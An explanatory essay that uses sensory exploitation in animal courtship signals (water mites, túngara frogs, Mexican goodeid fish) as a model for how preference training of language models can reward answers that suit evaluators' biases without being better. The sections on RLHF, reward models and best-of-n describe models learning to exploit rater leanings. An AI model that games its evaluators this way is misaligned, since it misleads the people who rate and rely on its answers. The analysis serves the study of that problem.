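# Sensory exploitation in animal signals as a model for AI outputs that exploit evaluators' biases

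## How signals come to exploit a receiver's biases, and how training on ratings resembles it

In animal communication, sensory exploitation is the evolution of a signal that succeeds because it fits a bias the receiver already had, whether or not the signal carries useful information. Biologists developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, mainly to explain courtship displays. Something similar appears to happen when developers train language models partly on ratings of their answers. An answer can earn a high rating by suiting the rater's habits of judgement without being a better answer.

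The water mite *Neumania papillator* is a standard example from biology. Its eyes cannot form images. To hunt, it perches on a water plant with its first four legs held out into the water, called the net stance, and waits for the vibrations of passing copepods, which are small crustaceans. When it feels them, it turns and grabs. A courting male who has detected a female by her chemical traces circles her and trembles his legs at a frequency close to a copepod's. She turns and often clutches him as she would prey, which does him no harm, and he learns where she is facing. He then deposits packets of sperm in front of her and fans water over them towards her, which probably carries his pheromones to her. She stops hunting and begins to court only after those chemicals arrive.

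Heather Proctor, the zoologist who described this sequence in 1991, tested whether the males were drawing on a hunting response. If they were, hungry females should react to them more. Unfed females did turn towards males and clutch them significantly more often than fed females. Grether (2010), in *The Evolution of Mate Preferences, Sensory Biases, and Indicator Traits*, concludes that the female's "preference" for trembling males appears to be nothing more than her unmodified response to prey.

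### Signals, cues and biases

In this exchange the male is the sender and the female is the receiver. She readily grabs at anything that vibrates like a copepod. This is a receiver bias, a tendency to respond more strongly to some feature whether or not it indicates anything of value to the receiver. Vibrations from a copepod usually indicate food, but she also responds to a male's vibrations, which don't.

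The vibrations of a real copepod are a cue. They inform the mite, but they did not evolve for that purpose, and a copepod gains nothing when a mite detects it. The male's trembling is a signal because its effect on females shaped its evolution.

Some biologists define a signal more strictly. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, adopts a definition under which the receiver's response must also have evolved to be affected by the signal. Smit uses "coercion" for behaviour that evolved to affect a receiver whose response did not evolve to be affected by it. A shove is an example, and so would be the mite's trembling, at least when it first appeared. On Smit's account, coercive behaviour can later become a true signal through a process called sensory manipulation. Signals can also arise through ritualization, in which a cue becomes a signal. For example, a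 dog about to bite bares its teeth, other dogs benefit from noticing, and over generations the bared teeth become a threat display. The receiver benefits from paying attention from the start in ritualization, but not necessarily in sensory manipulation. Smit reports evidence that fewer signals began through sensory manipulation, so the mite is probably not typical of how animals came to signal.

The stricter definition excludes, by stipulation, the displays that matter most here. *Honesty, reliability, and information content of floral signals* uses almost the same definition, adds that sender and receiver generally both benefit, and then has to make an exception for flowers that attract pollinators without offering nectar or any other reward. The looser definition counts anything shaped by its effect on receivers as a signal, so it covers both the mite and the rewardless flower without an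 exception. Whether either one is deceptive depends on how deception is defined.

### A family of models

When a signal reaches an animal, the sense organ converts it into nerve impulses. The brain then detects the signal, categorizes it, assesses it and chooses a response. A bias can enter at any of these stages, and biologists have given the results overlapping names, partly according to the stage they had in mind.

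*Pre-existing bias* is the broadest term. It covers biases anywhere from the sense organ to the final decision, with an emphasis on traits that evolved after the bias. The textbook case is the green swordtail, a fish whose males have a long extension of the tail fin called a sword. The biologist Alexandra Basolo found evidence that females' preference for the sword evolved before the sword did. The same bias can favour different traits in different lineages, depending on which traits the males produce.

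*Sensory exploitation* in its original, narrower sense concerns the early stages of perception, meaning the sense organ and its first coding of the signal. Selection modifies a trait that males already have so that it stimulates females' senses more strongly. The usual example is the túngara frog, whose calls seemed to have evolved a pitch that suits the females' hearing, though biologists now dispute that evolutionary history.

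A *sensory trap* works on the later stages. The signal triggers a whole response that evolved for another purpose, such as feeding or hiding, but only if it resembles the original stimulus closely enough. Males of the fiddler crab *Uca beebei* sometimes build a mud pillar at the mouth of their burrow. Females looking for a mate cross open ground between burrows, where predators can catch them, and crabs on the surface tend to run to upright objects and hide behind them. A female who runs to a pillar ends up next to the male who built it.

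Under this classification, the water mite's signal is a sensory trap, although Proctor presented it as sensory exploitation. Such overlaps are common in the literature. Grether lists five of the terms in use and says they share the idea that a mating preference need not be adaptive in the context of mating. In the broad sense, which is the sense required for a comparison with language models, sensory exploitation includes traps and any other signal that succeeds through a bias that existed before the signal did.

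The sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that swims up rivers to breed, shows in more detail how a sensory trap can evolve. Migrating adults find suitable spawning grounds by following the smell of larvae already living in a stream. That smell includes a bile acid, 3kPZS, which mature males also release from their gills in large quantities. Females ready to spawn follow it to the males' nests. Other lamprey species have 3kPZS in the larval odour but not in a male pheromone, which suggests that the migratory response evolved before the male signal.

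Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses*, asked whether females' older response to 3kPZS had changed since males began to exploit it. They released migrating females, not yet mature, below a fork in a Michigan river and pumped odours into the two channels. Spawning females can tell males from larvae because larvae also release a second compound that cancels the attraction. The migrating females were attracted to synthetic mixtures of the two compounds, whether in larval or male proportions, and showed no preference when offered both mixtures. Only 31 of the 140 females in that last comparison swam far enough to count, so a modest preference could have gone unnoticed. When offered the complete natural odours, they did prefer that of larvae. The attraction to 3kPZS therefore still guides migration, while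 males also use it for courtship.

All three models fit inside a larger one called *sensory drive*, which the biologist John Endler developed from the late 1980s. *Endless forms of sexual selection* defines it as a model of how environment, senses and courtship signals affect one another's evolution, with pre-existing bias and sensory exploitation included. The process runs in a circle:

- An animal's surroundings shape its senses and brain, through the need to find food and avoid predators.
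- Those senses and that brain influence which mates it prefers.
- The preferences favour whichever male traits stimulate them most.
- The traits work better in some places and at some times than in others, so males come to display there, within the limits that predators and rivals set.
- The choice of place changes the conditions under which the animals see, hear, hunt and hide, and the circle begins again.

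Pre-existing bias, sensory exploitation and sensory traps focus on the early part of the cycle, in which a property of the receiver leads to a preference and the preference leads to a trait. Sensory drive also covers where that property came from and what happens to it afterwards. In Trinidad, for example, female guppies prefer males with orange spots, and guppies of both sexes eat orange fruit that falls into their streams. Grether finds that a single environmental gradient appears to have shaped both the males' colouring and the females' sensory bias.

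### Five kinds of bias

Why would a receiver have a bias that others can use? One list, adapted from the crab biologist John Christy, gives five possible origins.

1. The bias once served a function that the animal has since lost.
2. It is a by-product of how the animal is built and may never have served any function.
3. It serves a function elsewhere in the animal's life. The mite's grab at vibrations and the crab's run for cover are of this kind.
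4. It serves a function in courtship itself, but it is so basic to the senses or the brain that it also steers whatever courtship signals evolve next.
5. It arose by mutation, never did anything useful, and selection never removed it.

The clearest demonstrations of biases that arise as by-products come from simulations. In the 1990s several biologists trained small artificial neural networks to recognise a target signal and ignore others. The trained networks also responded to signals that had played no part in their training but happened to stimulate the same internal coding. The biologists called these responses hidden preferences. Networks that had learned the same target by different paths ended up with different hidden preferences. Critics objected that the networks were far simpler than any brain, but defenders answered that more complex networks should have more hidden preferences.

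The list also helps with an old puzzle about mate choice. If a female gains nothing by choosing one male over another, selection should not maintain her preference. But if the preference comes from a bias that helps her catch food, selection can maintain the bias even if it brings no benefit in mate choice. Once females use the bias to choose mates, selection also acts on its costs and benefits there. Grether expects most preferences that started as sensory biases to evolve in response.

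### What would show that a trait arose this way

It is easy to imagine a bias that a display might suit, so a case should meet Basolo's four criteria before anyone concludes that a trait evolved through a pre-existing bias. First, the species must have the trait, prefer it and use it in choosing mates. Second, the species' ancestors must have lacked the trait or had it only in a primitive form. Third, the ancestors must already have had the preference. Fourth, a bias in the senses or brain must accurately and specifically predict the direction of the preference.

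The order in which a trait and the preference for it evolved matters because theories of mate choice predict different orders. If a trait began as a mark of good health or good genes, the trait should come first and the preference later. In the geneticist Ronald Fisher's runaway process, females who prefer a trait have sons who carry it, and the preference and trait evolve together. Only receiver-bias models predict that the preference comes first. But a preference can begin as a bias and persist because it later proves useful, and Grether thinks both processes have probably contributed to the guppy's preference for orange.

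The criterion of ancestral preference is hard to test directly. As *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches* points out, nobody can run a behavioural experiment on a fossil species, so biologists have to infer what ancestors preferred from the behaviour of living relatives. If related species that lack the trait still respond to it, the most likely explanation is that they inherited the response from a common ancestor.

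In the water mite, the bias predicts the signal with unusual precision, since anyone who knew how copepods vibrate could have guessed how males tremble. The order in which the two evolved is less certain. In 1992 Proctor reconstructed the family tree of related mites from 28 characteristics and found two equally plausible histories. In one, the net stance evolved first and male trembling evolved later, twice, as sensory exploitation predicts. In the other, stance and trembling appeared together in a common ancestor, which neither supports nor contradicts the idea. The case for sensory exploitation in the mite therefore rests more on the hunger experiment and the match with copepods than on the family tree.

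### Training on ratings

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece from a set of probabilities for what comes next. It first gets those probabilities from a very large body of existing writing. At that stage it can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. One of the steps that turn it into an assistant is preference training, in which developers adjust the model to produce outputs that evaluators prefer. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), goes roughly as follows.

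The model produces two answers to the same question. They differ because it generates each piece of text partly by chance.

An evaluator reads both outputs and picks one. The evaluator may be a paid rater or an ordinary user, and is sometimes another language model following written instructions. Only the choice is recorded, usually without the reason for it.

*A reward model.* Developers collect many such picks and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the picks. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the chance of a pick depend only on the gap between the two scores:

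chance that the evaluator picks A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that an evaluator prefers either one over the other is 50%. The chance that the evaluator prefers the higher-scoring answer rises to 73% with a gap of 1 and 88% with a gap of 2. The reward model can now replace the evaluators and score millions of answers that no person will read. Like the systems in which biologists found hidden preferences, it is a trained neural network.

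*Adjustment.* The language model answers fresh questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers generally subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because a model that chases the score without restraint can end up producing strange text. A number, β (beta), sets the weight of the penalty. If the training ran to its ideal end, every possible answer would have this probability:

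new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". Answers with higher scores gain share from those with lower scores, and a smaller β makes the gain rise more steeply with score.

Training can turn a slight preference among evaluators into a near-constant feature of the model's answers, even though no evaluator asked for that. Suppose evaluators choose the answer with a friendly opening line 55% of the time when two answers are equally good, and the original model used such a line in half its answers. A reward model that learns this preference exactly gives the friendly line a bonus of about 0.2. The trained model would then use the line in about 88% of its answers with β at 0.1, and about 98% with β at 0.05. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions about any particular model, because real training stops short of the theoretical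 optimum and reward models can learn such preferences too weakly or too strongly.

Direct preference optimization, a simpler method from 2023, reaches much the same result without a separate reward model. It uses the relation above in reverse, treating the language model's own change in probabilities as the score, and trains the model directly to make the picked answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The result still depends on which answers the evaluators pick.

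Another method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. The model produces n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If half of all answers open with the friendly line and only that line raises the score, then when n is 16, the user sees an answer without it only if all 16 lack it. That happens once in 65,536 times. In practice, other differences between answers also affect the score, so the effect is weaker, but selection still favors the friendly line. Developers can apply a similar filter to whole models by building several versions and releasing the one that wins the most votes in side-by-side comparisons.

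Some training doesn't use preferences of this kind. In mathematics and programming, developers can often have a computer check answers and reward the model only for correct ones. Preference training matters most where no such check exists, as in most advice, explanation and conversation.

Its parts line up with those of the biological story as follows, leaving aside for now the limits of the match.

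| Animal signalling | Preference training |
|---|---|
| Sender: the courting male | The language model |
| Receiver: the female | The evaluator, or the reward model standing in |
| Receiver bias: grabbing at whatever vibrates like prey | The evaluator's bias: a leaning towards some feature of an answer |
| Trait: leg-trembling | Output feature: a friendly opening line, for instance |
| Selection: males with the favoured trait mate more often | Reward: answers with the favoured feature score higher and become more probable |

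## The túngara frog's extra note, and how to show that a bias came first

To demonstrate sensory exploitation, researchers must show that the bias is older than the signal and that receivers respond to the signal itself, not to something that accompanies it. The same two requirements apply when a language model's friendly opening lines seem to win over its raters. Biologists have debated both for decades in the túngara frog. Ron (2008), in *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, repeated the central experiment with one change to the sound and got a different result.

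The túngara frog, *Engystomops pustulosus*, is a small frog of the American tropics. In the rainy season, males gather at night and call, and females move among them and choose a mate largely by sound. Akre (2010) describes a call that begins with a low-frequency sweep, the whine, and may end with a burst of higher sound, the chuck. A male can whine alone or add one to seven chucks.

A whine is enough to attract a female, but *Sexual Selection and the Animal's Mating Mind* (Ryan, 2023) reports that a single chuck makes the call about five times as attractive. Every male can produce chucks, yet males add them only when competing vocally with other males. They may hold back partly because the fringe-lipped bat, which hunts frogs by their calls, is also about five times as attracted to a call with chucks.

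### The original argument

A frog's inner ear has one organ, the amphibian papilla, that responds to low frequencies and another, the basilar papilla, that responds to high ones. In 1990 Michael Ryan, James Fox, Walter Wilczynski and Stanley Rand reported that the túngara female's basilar papilla responds best to frequencies somewhat below those of the average chuck. That would explain why females prefer lower chucks, which come from larger males.

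The team then looked at *E. coloradorum*, a related frog from Ecuador whose males do not chuck. Its ears had the same tuning, which suggested that the tuning was older than the chuck. Ryan and his colleagues therefore rejected Fisher's runaway process and natural selection as explanations of the preference, and called their alternative sensory exploitation.

The team chose *E. coloradorum* even though the túngara frog has a closer relative, *E. petersi*. In an interview in *Revisiting Ryan et al. 1990* (Sridhar, 2017), Ryan explained that some populations of *E. petersi* reportedly made complex calls, so the common ancestor of *E. petersi* and the túngara frog might already have chucked. The team therefore used a species one branch further out on the family tree.

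Shared tuning shows that a preference for chucks is possible, but not that females whose own males never chuck would choose a male who did. Ryan and Rand supplied that evidence in 1993. They added three túngara chucks to the end of the *E. coloradorum* call, and *E. coloradorum* females preferred the altered call. If females on both main branches of the genus liked chucks, and males on only one branch made them, the preference probably goes back to the ancestor of the whole genus. That would satisfy Basolo's requirement that the preference be older than the trait.

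### Ron's two-speaker test

The 1993 reconstruction rested on the preferences of only two *Engystomops* species. Ron retested *E. coloradorum* and added two more species without chucks, *E. randi* and a then-unnamed species listed in the paper as *E.* sp. D. In early 2005 he caught females from choruses in western Ecuador and tested them at night in a dark, padded chamber with a speaker at each end.

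The two speakers took turns playing the same male's call, one plain and the other with a single synthetic túngara chuck on the end. The whines had the same peak loudness, and Ron randomised which side played which call. Each female sat under a funnel in the middle for three minutes while the calls played. Ron then lifted the funnel and counted a choice when she came within 10 cm of a speaker. Ryan's group used the same threshold, and Ryan told Sridhar that the journey to a speaker would be about 80 metres at human scale, so a choice takes some commitment.

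Females might have failed to choose the chuck because the test set-up discouraged them from choosing at all. Ron checked this by offering females their own species' call against white noise. Females chose the call by 19 to 2 in *E. coloradorum*, 18 to 2 in *E. randi* and 45 to 1 in the unnamed species.

Adding a chuck did not make the call more attractive in any of the three species. The call with a chuck drew 11 of 20 *E. coloradorum* females, 5 of 19 *E. randi* and 6 of 19 of the unnamed species. Ron combined these counts with results from earlier experiments on other frogs, including *Physalaemus enesefae*, which belongs to the most closely related genus.

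| Species or population | Do males chuck? | Chose plain call | Chose call with chuck | Share choosing chuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. petersi*, Yasuní | Yes | 2 | 13 | 87% |
| *E. pustulosus* (túngara frog) | Yes | 527 | 3,135 | 86% |
| *E. petersi*, Puyo | No | 7 | 15 | 68% |
| *E. petersi*, La Selva | No | 7 | 11 | 61% |
| *E. coloradorum* | No | 9 | 11 | 55% |
| *P. enesefae* | No | 15 | 12 | 44% |
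| *E.* sp. D | No | 13 | 6 | 32% |
| *E. randi* | No | 14 | 5 | 26% |

Ron's table prints the túngara share as 0.950, but his counts give 0.856. That is about six females to one, close to the fivefold preference that Ryan reports, whereas 0.950 would mean nineteen to one. The preference itself is not in doubt. *Nineteen Years Of Consistently Positive And Strong Female Mate Preferences* (Ryan, Akre and colleagues, 2019) describes it as consistent from year to year, although individual females vary.

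Ron also reports that *E. randi* females significantly preferred the plain call (p = 0.041). However, an exact two-sided binomial test on the 14 to 5 split gives p = 0.064, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The data are therefore fairly strong evidence that chucks don't attract *E. randi* females, but weaker evidence that chucks repel them.

### Three chucks or one

Ron and the earlier team sampled the same population of *E. coloradorum* and got different results. The most likely reason is that Ryan and Rand had added three chucks, whereas Ron added one, as researchers had done in the tests on the túngara frog and *P. enesefae*.

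The *E. coloradorum* call is relatively weak, so additions change it a lot. Ron found that one chuck raises its total energy by 29%, and three chucks raise it by almost 100%. Frogs tend to prefer calls with more energy, and a large enough difference in energy can cancel or reverse a preference based on something else. The females in 1993 may therefore have chosen the altered call because it had so much more energy, and would perhaps have done the same if any other noise of equal energy had been added.

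A general liking for energetic calls is itself a receiver bias, and chucks could have evolved by exploiting it, but it does not look strong enough to explain the túngara females' preference. One chuck adds only 7% to the energy of a túngara call, yet 86% of females choose the call with the chuck, whereas a 29% increase in energy left *E. coloradorum* females close to indifferent. A bias toward energetic calls would also not lead us to expect a chuck in particular, since a longer or louder whine would have served as well.

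None of the experiments that Ron discusses gave *E. coloradorum* females a choice between three chucks and another sound of the same energy, which would be the obvious way to settle the matter. His energy explanation fits the numbers, but it is still an inference from two experiments run years apart, one by him and one by Ryan's team.

### Which came first

Ron then estimated what the frogs' ancestors had preferred by building a family tree from DNA and using a statistical model to work backwards from the living species. The model showed no preference for chucks in the common ancestor of the genus, where the sensory exploitation account requires one. This held even when he replaced his own *E. coloradorum* result with Ryan and Rand's.

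He also tested whether the chuck and the preference for it evolved together. He compared a model in which the two change independently with one in which a lineage's chance of gaining or losing the preference depends on whether its males chuck, and vice versa. The Bayes factor was 3.6 in favour of dependence. On the scale Ron used, where anything above 2 counts as positive evidence, the data are about six times as probable if the two evolved together as if they evolved independently. This pattern fits the runaway process or theories in which the trait indicates good genes.

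Ron's result does not rule out sensory exploitation entirely. As Ron notes, citing Endler and Basolo, a preference could come first and a trait follow so soon afterwards that both changes fall on the same branch of the tree and look simultaneous. But the result does contradict the 1993 account, which put the two changes on different branches.

Ron had preference data for eight groups of frogs, covering only about half the species in the genus, though that was twice as many as Ryan and Rand had. To test how the missing species might affect his result, he filled the gaps at random, giving each untested species a 50% chance of having the preference. This favored sensory exploitation, because only a quarter of the tested groups had the preference. In all 20 trials the ancestor's state was ambiguous, with an average probability of 0.485 that it had the preference. Ron concludes that more sampling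 is unlikely to rescue the original account. The trials also show that the missing species could matter, since filling the gaps changed a fairly clear "no" to roughly even odds.

Ron's method of scoring the preferences is a further weakness. The model needed a yes or a no for each group, and he recorded a yes only where the result was statistically significant. Each test used about 20 females. A test of that size would detect a preference for chucks in *E. coloradorum* more than nine times in ten if it were as strong as in túngara females, but would miss it more than half the time if 70% of the females liked chucks.

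The two *E. petersi* populations without chucks show the problem. Between them 26 of 40 females chose the chuck, and both populations went into the analysis as lacking the preference. Perhaps they do lack it. But a moderate liking for chucks among females whose males do not make them is what sensory exploitation predicts, and scoring it as absent makes chuck and preference look more tightly linked than they may be. (It could equally be left over from ancestors that did chuck.)

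Because small samples could hide real preferences, Ron ran a second reconstruction using the actual proportions. It estimated that 53% of females in the ancestor of the whole genus would have chosen the chuck, which is almost no preference. For the ancestor of the branch that contains the túngara frog and *E. petersi*, it estimated 81%. Ron accepts that sensory exploitation could have happened within that branch if its ancestor did not already make the chuck, but his data could not establish whether it did.

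### What the ear explains

The 1990 argument also proposed a mechanism in which a plain whine stimulates only the low-frequency organ of the inner ear, a whine with a chuck stimulates the high-frequency organ too, and the extra stimulation makes the call attractive. Ron tested this by measuring how much of each call's energy lay above 1.5 kHz, the frequency below which the high-frequency organ does not respond.

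Calls with chucks had no more high-frequency energy than calls without them. In the Yasuní population of *E. petersi*, whose males do chuck, only 13% of the energy was above 1.5 kHz, compared with 38% in *E. coloradorum*. Unlike the túngara call, the *E. coloradorum* call also matched its females' hearing almost perfectly.

Males of *E. coloradorum* and several of its relatives sometimes end a call with a high-frequency flourish that resembles a chuck but lacks its sudden jump in loudness and some of its harmonic structure. Ron left these endings out of the calls he played to females, but for the energy measurements he used only calls that had them, so that he was comparing ornamented calls with ornamented calls. This is a reasonable choice, but the measurements don't show how a bare whine would have scored. Because males sometimes add these endings, *E. coloradorum* was also never quite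 the species that the original argument required, one whose females had heard only whines.

Still, females of three species were not drawn to a call with an added high-frequency sound. Ron concludes that later processing in the brain must play an active part in the choice, and that a female's preference cannot be predicted only from what excites her ear.

### The response from Ryan's group

Ryan knew of the challenge before it was published, because he commented on Ron's manuscript and was one of three holders of the grant that funded the work. *Publications*, his laboratory's list of its papers at the University of Texas at Austin, includes none from 2008 to 2026 whose title indicates a reply, though a paper on another subject could contain one. The title of a 2024 paper by Luke Larter and Ryan describes females' preference for more elaborate calls as an outcome of how males interact in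 a chorus, which suggests that the group has moved on to other explanations.

When Sridhar asked in 2016 whether the main findings of the 1990 paper still held, Ryan said that they did. He cited a review in which he and Molly Cummings counted a couple of hundred studies as support for sensory bias, sensory exploitation and sensory traps. Those studies help to show whether such things happen in animals generally, but they provide little evidence about the order of events in one genus of frogs.

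But a better defence of Ryan is that the 1990 paper was about the tuning of the ear and the preference for lower chucks over higher ones, and Ron did not vary the pitch of his chucks. The measurements Ron used agree with the paper, since they put the high-frequency peak of the túngara call about 0.4 kHz above the pitch to which the females' ears respond best. Females may well have inherited ears that favour low chucks. The claim that lost its support is the 1993 one, that females liked chucks as such before any male made one.

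The two biologists disagree about how far the ear governs choice. The 1990 paper stated that nobody had found a mechanism that overrides the ear's bias. In 2016 Ryan did not think anyone had found one since, but he said he would now word the point differently because females of some species attend more to timing. Ron offers a counterexample in the frog *E. randi*, in which more stimulation produced rejection. It is a weak counterexample because the result is so narrow, but the indifference of *E. coloradorum* is still awkward for anyone who expects preference to follow stimulation.

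### Two things called sensory bias

Part of the confusion comes from the idea of sensory bias. In 2005 Rebecca Fuller, David Houle and Joseph Travis argued that biologists use it to explain two different things. One is the design of signals, in which males evolve traits that stimulate females' senses effectively. The other is the origin of preferences, in which females come to prefer certain traits because selection shaped their senses for some other purpose.

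A male's call that suits a female's ear is not evidence that her preference is a by-product, because the two could match under any theory of mate choice, including those in which call and preference evolved together. Showing that the preference is a by-product requires identifying the selection that produced it. Proctor did this for the water mite by tying the female's response to hunting. The 1990 frog study dated the tuning relative to the chuck but did not establish what the tuning was for.

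*A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model* (Fuller, 2009) later used simulated neural networks to test whether selection on feeding preferences also changes mating preferences. The effects were small and inconsistent. Selection on feeding could influence where mating preferences started, but the link did not constrain how the two evolved together. The simulations do not measure how often this happens in real animals, but they suggest that a shared sensory system is not enough on its own to turn a food preference into a lasting mate preference.

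### Diminishing returns

If females do have a bias towards chucks, wherever it came from, why do males stop at seven? In 2011 Karin Akre, Ryan and three colleagues published an experiment in Panama that suggests the reason lies with the females. They played pairs of calls to females, with the same whine but different numbers of chucks, and measured how strongly the females preferred the call with more.

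The answer depended on the ratio. Going from one chuck to two doubles the number, and going from five to six adds only a fifth, so the same extra chuck counts for much less. Ryan reports that the ratio between the two numbers explained 84% of the variation in the strength of preference, while the absolute difference explained 12%. This pattern follows Weber's law, a rule from the study of human perception:

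ΔI = kI

Here I is the size of a stimulus, ΔI is the smallest change that the receiver notices, and k is a constant. If k were 0.2, an animal would notice one item added to five, but it would take two added to ten for it to notice a change.

To test whether predation could explain the limit, the team ran the same comparison with fringe-lipped bats, which prey on the frogs. The bats also judged by ratio, which explained 74% of the variation in their preferences, against 8% for the absolute difference. Each additional chuck therefore adds less risk as well as less appeal. If the added risk stayed constant while the added appeal shrank, the danger of further chucks would eventually outweigh their benefit. In UT Austin News' *Females Can Place Limits on Evolution of Attractive Features in Males*, Akre concludes that predation is unlikely to limit the number of chucks and that females' cognition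 does.

That may be too strong. If risk and appeal shrink at about the same rate, predation still matters, and Ryan's later account still treats natural selection as an important check on elaborate displays, with perception as an additional limit. The university's article also describes females as losing the ability to detect differences between elaborate calls, but the experiment measured which call they approached. A female may hear the sixth chuck and not care about it. Either way, the male has to add more and more chucks to gain the same advantage over his rivals, and at some point even a little extra effort would make another one not worth producing.

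## The fish tail that looks like food, and how receivers adapt

Research on the túngara frog mostly examined what females preferred before males produced the signal. A bias can also change after a signal begins to exploit it. If receivers lose food, time or offspring by responding, selection will favour those that respond less or respond more carefully. The evaluators of a language model's answers may or may not adapt in the same way, but a group of Mexican fish shows how it can happen in animals.

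The Goodeinae are about 36 species of small, live-bearing freshwater fish from central Mexico. In a few species the males have a yellow band along the end of the tail, and in some of these a black stripe next to the band makes it stand out. When the tail ripples, the band looks like a quivering yellow worm or insect larva, about as long as the damselfly larvae the fish eat. Their family tree suggests that the band evolved separately at least six times.

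In 2005 Constantino Macías Garcia and Elvia Ramirez, of the National Autonomous University of Mexico, published four experiments on six of the species. They scored each species' yellow band by how strongly it contrasted with the rest of the tail. *Ameca splendens* scored highest, followed by *Chapalichthys pardalis* and *Xenotoca variata*. The band of *Xenoophorus captivus* is barely visible, and males of *Xenotoca eiseni* and *Characodon audax* have none.

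### Mates and bites

To test whether females prefer males with the band, the two biologists gave each female a choice of two males of equal size and timed how long she stayed within a body length of each. In the three species with conspicuous bands, they paired males whose natural bands differed in intensity. In all six species, they also painted a band on one male of each pair with nail varnish. For the species without conspicuous bands, they later swapped which male had the painted band and tested the females again, to rule out other differences between the males.

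Females of all six species spent significantly more time with the male whose band was more conspicuous. The result for *C. audax* matters most because its lineage split from the others earliest and its males have plain black tails. Its females' response to a yellow band is therefore probably older than the band, as Basolo's criteria for a pre-existing bias require.

Time spent near a male is only an indirect measure of mate choice, although it predicts mating in a related species. A female who stays near a yellow band may be interested in food rather than mating. This is less of a problem for the claim that the band began as a sensory trap, in which a response to food brings females to males. But *C. audax* females and females of a banded species may visit males for different reasons.

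The second experiment measured feeding directly. The biologists kept fish without food for a day and then showed them the tails of two live fish, one with a conspicuous band and one without. Each tail stuck out of a small box that hid the rest of the fish, and a motor rocked the boxes so the tails moved. Males and females of the three species without conspicuous bands bit the banded tail and visited it significantly more than the plain one. *X. variata* and *C. pardalis* did not bite it, and *A. splendens* did so only occasionally. Across the six species, feeding responses were weaker in species with more elaborate bands, while females' attraction to banded males stayed strong.

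A weaker stimulus can't explain the drop in *C. pardalis* and *A. splendens*, because the biologists tested both species with the most conspicuous tails, those of *A. splendens*. They tested the other species with tails of *X. variata*.

In the third experiment, they offered *C. audax* a choice between a banded tail and a real damselfly larva of the same length as the band. The fish approached and attacked the tail before turning to the larva (p = 0.007). The published statistic matches a split of 16 to 4 if each of the 20 fish counted once. But the biologists tested the fish in groups, so one fish may have followed another, and the evidence may be weaker than the p-value indicates. Still, fish with no experience of the band in their own species seem to respond to it more strongly than to real prey.

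### The chase-away model

A model that Holland and Rice had proposed in *Chase-away sexual selection* (1998) may explain why feeding responses fall in the species with the most elaborate bands. In this model, males and females evolve against each other in four steps.

1. *Exploitation.* A new male trait happens to fit a bias that females already have. It draws them into mating more often, or with different males, than is best for them.
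2. *Cost.* Females who respond strongly leave fewer surviving young than females who respond weakly.
3. *Resistance.* Selection therefore makes females less responsive, and the original trait no longer has the same effect.
4. *Exaggeration.* Males with a larger or brighter version of the trait can still overcome the resistance. They mate more, the trait grows, and the cycle returns to the second step.

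The usual theories of sexual selection hold that males are elaborate because females prefer elaborate males, while the chase-away model holds that they are elaborate because females have become harder to attract. The two can be hard to tell apart by watching which males mate, since a female who resists all but the brightest males ends up with the same mates as one who prefers bright males. However, according to Pizzari and Snook's *Sexual conflict and sexual selection*, mate choice raises the average fitness of both sexes in traditional models, whereas in the chase-away hypothesis each sex evolves at the other's expense.

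Holland and Rice also predicted that females would often win. Males would then have burdensome ornaments that no longer give them an advantage, but a male without one would not stimulate females enough.

The model soon drew criticism, and Rice and Holland responded to Rosenthal and Servedio and to Getty in *Reply to Comments on the Chase-Away Model of Sexual Selection* (1999). The model was at first stated only in words. Rowe (2005) calls it compelling and credits Gavrilets and colleagues with a formal version in 2001. Rowe adds that some laboratory experiments and comparisons between species suggest arms races between the sexes. Rowe also notes that if resistance itself lowers an individual's fitness, the race may lower the fitness of the whole population.

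The Mexican fish fit the model only in part. Feeding responses fell, which looks like resistance, but females' attraction to banded males did not fall, and attraction is what the model expects females to lose. Males also stopped biting the band, to about the same degree as females. A male has no need to resist another male's courtship, so the likeliest pressure on both sexes was the cost of snapping at tails instead of food. (Males might also have inherited the change simply because they share most of their genes with females.)

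### A higher threshold or a finer distinction

A receiver can resist a mimic in different ways, and they don't have the same side effects. One is to require a stronger stimulus before responding at all. Suppose a fish snaps at anything whose strength as a stimulus exceeds a threshold T, that a larva has strength L, and that a male's band has strength B. The fish ignores the band only if T is greater than B. But the experiment with *C. audax* suggests that B is greater than L. So:

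if T > B and B > L, then T > L

A female with a response threshold high enough to ignore the band would also ignore the larva. She would escape the males' trap but lose a common kind of prey.

The alternative is for the female to distinguish the model (the larva) from the mimic (the band). If she can use another feature, such as the fish attached to the band, she can stop biting tails but still eat larvae and be attracted to males. Macías Garcia and Ramirez suggest that something like this happened, and that selection separated the feeding and sexual responses, which had started as one.

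They had no direct evidence of the mechanism, and their results are mixed. *X. variata* did not bite the bands of its own males, but when shown the more conspicuous tails of other species, it visited and bit them more. This could mean that its threshold had risen, or that it had come to recognise its own species' tails but not foreign ones. *A. splendens* rarely bit a band next to a plain tail, but in pilot trials it often did so when a larva was present. It may need another sign of food before it treats the band as food, which is hard to reconcile with a single threshold.

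Rowe's formal model also allows a female's sensitivity to change, which is how steeply her response rises as the male trait grows. A female with low sensitivity responds much the same to a plain male and an elaborate one. If her sensitivity is slightly negative, elaboration puts her off a little. Exaggerating the trait helps a male clear a higher threshold, but it doesn't help him with a female whose sensitivity is low or negative.

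The experiments also don't separate evolution from learning. A fish from a banded species may well have spent its life among banded males, and could have learned that their tails are not food. Raising fish of each species where they never see a band would show how much of the difference between species is inherited.

### What the band costs females

The chase-away model requires that the signal harm the exploited sex, but the 2005 experiments did not measure whether it harmed females. Macías Garcia and Saldívar Lemus (2012) measured this harm in *Foraging costs drive female resistance to a sensory trap*. They found that females forage less efficiently when they can see the band while hunting food that looks like it, and that the effect was larger in some species than in others.

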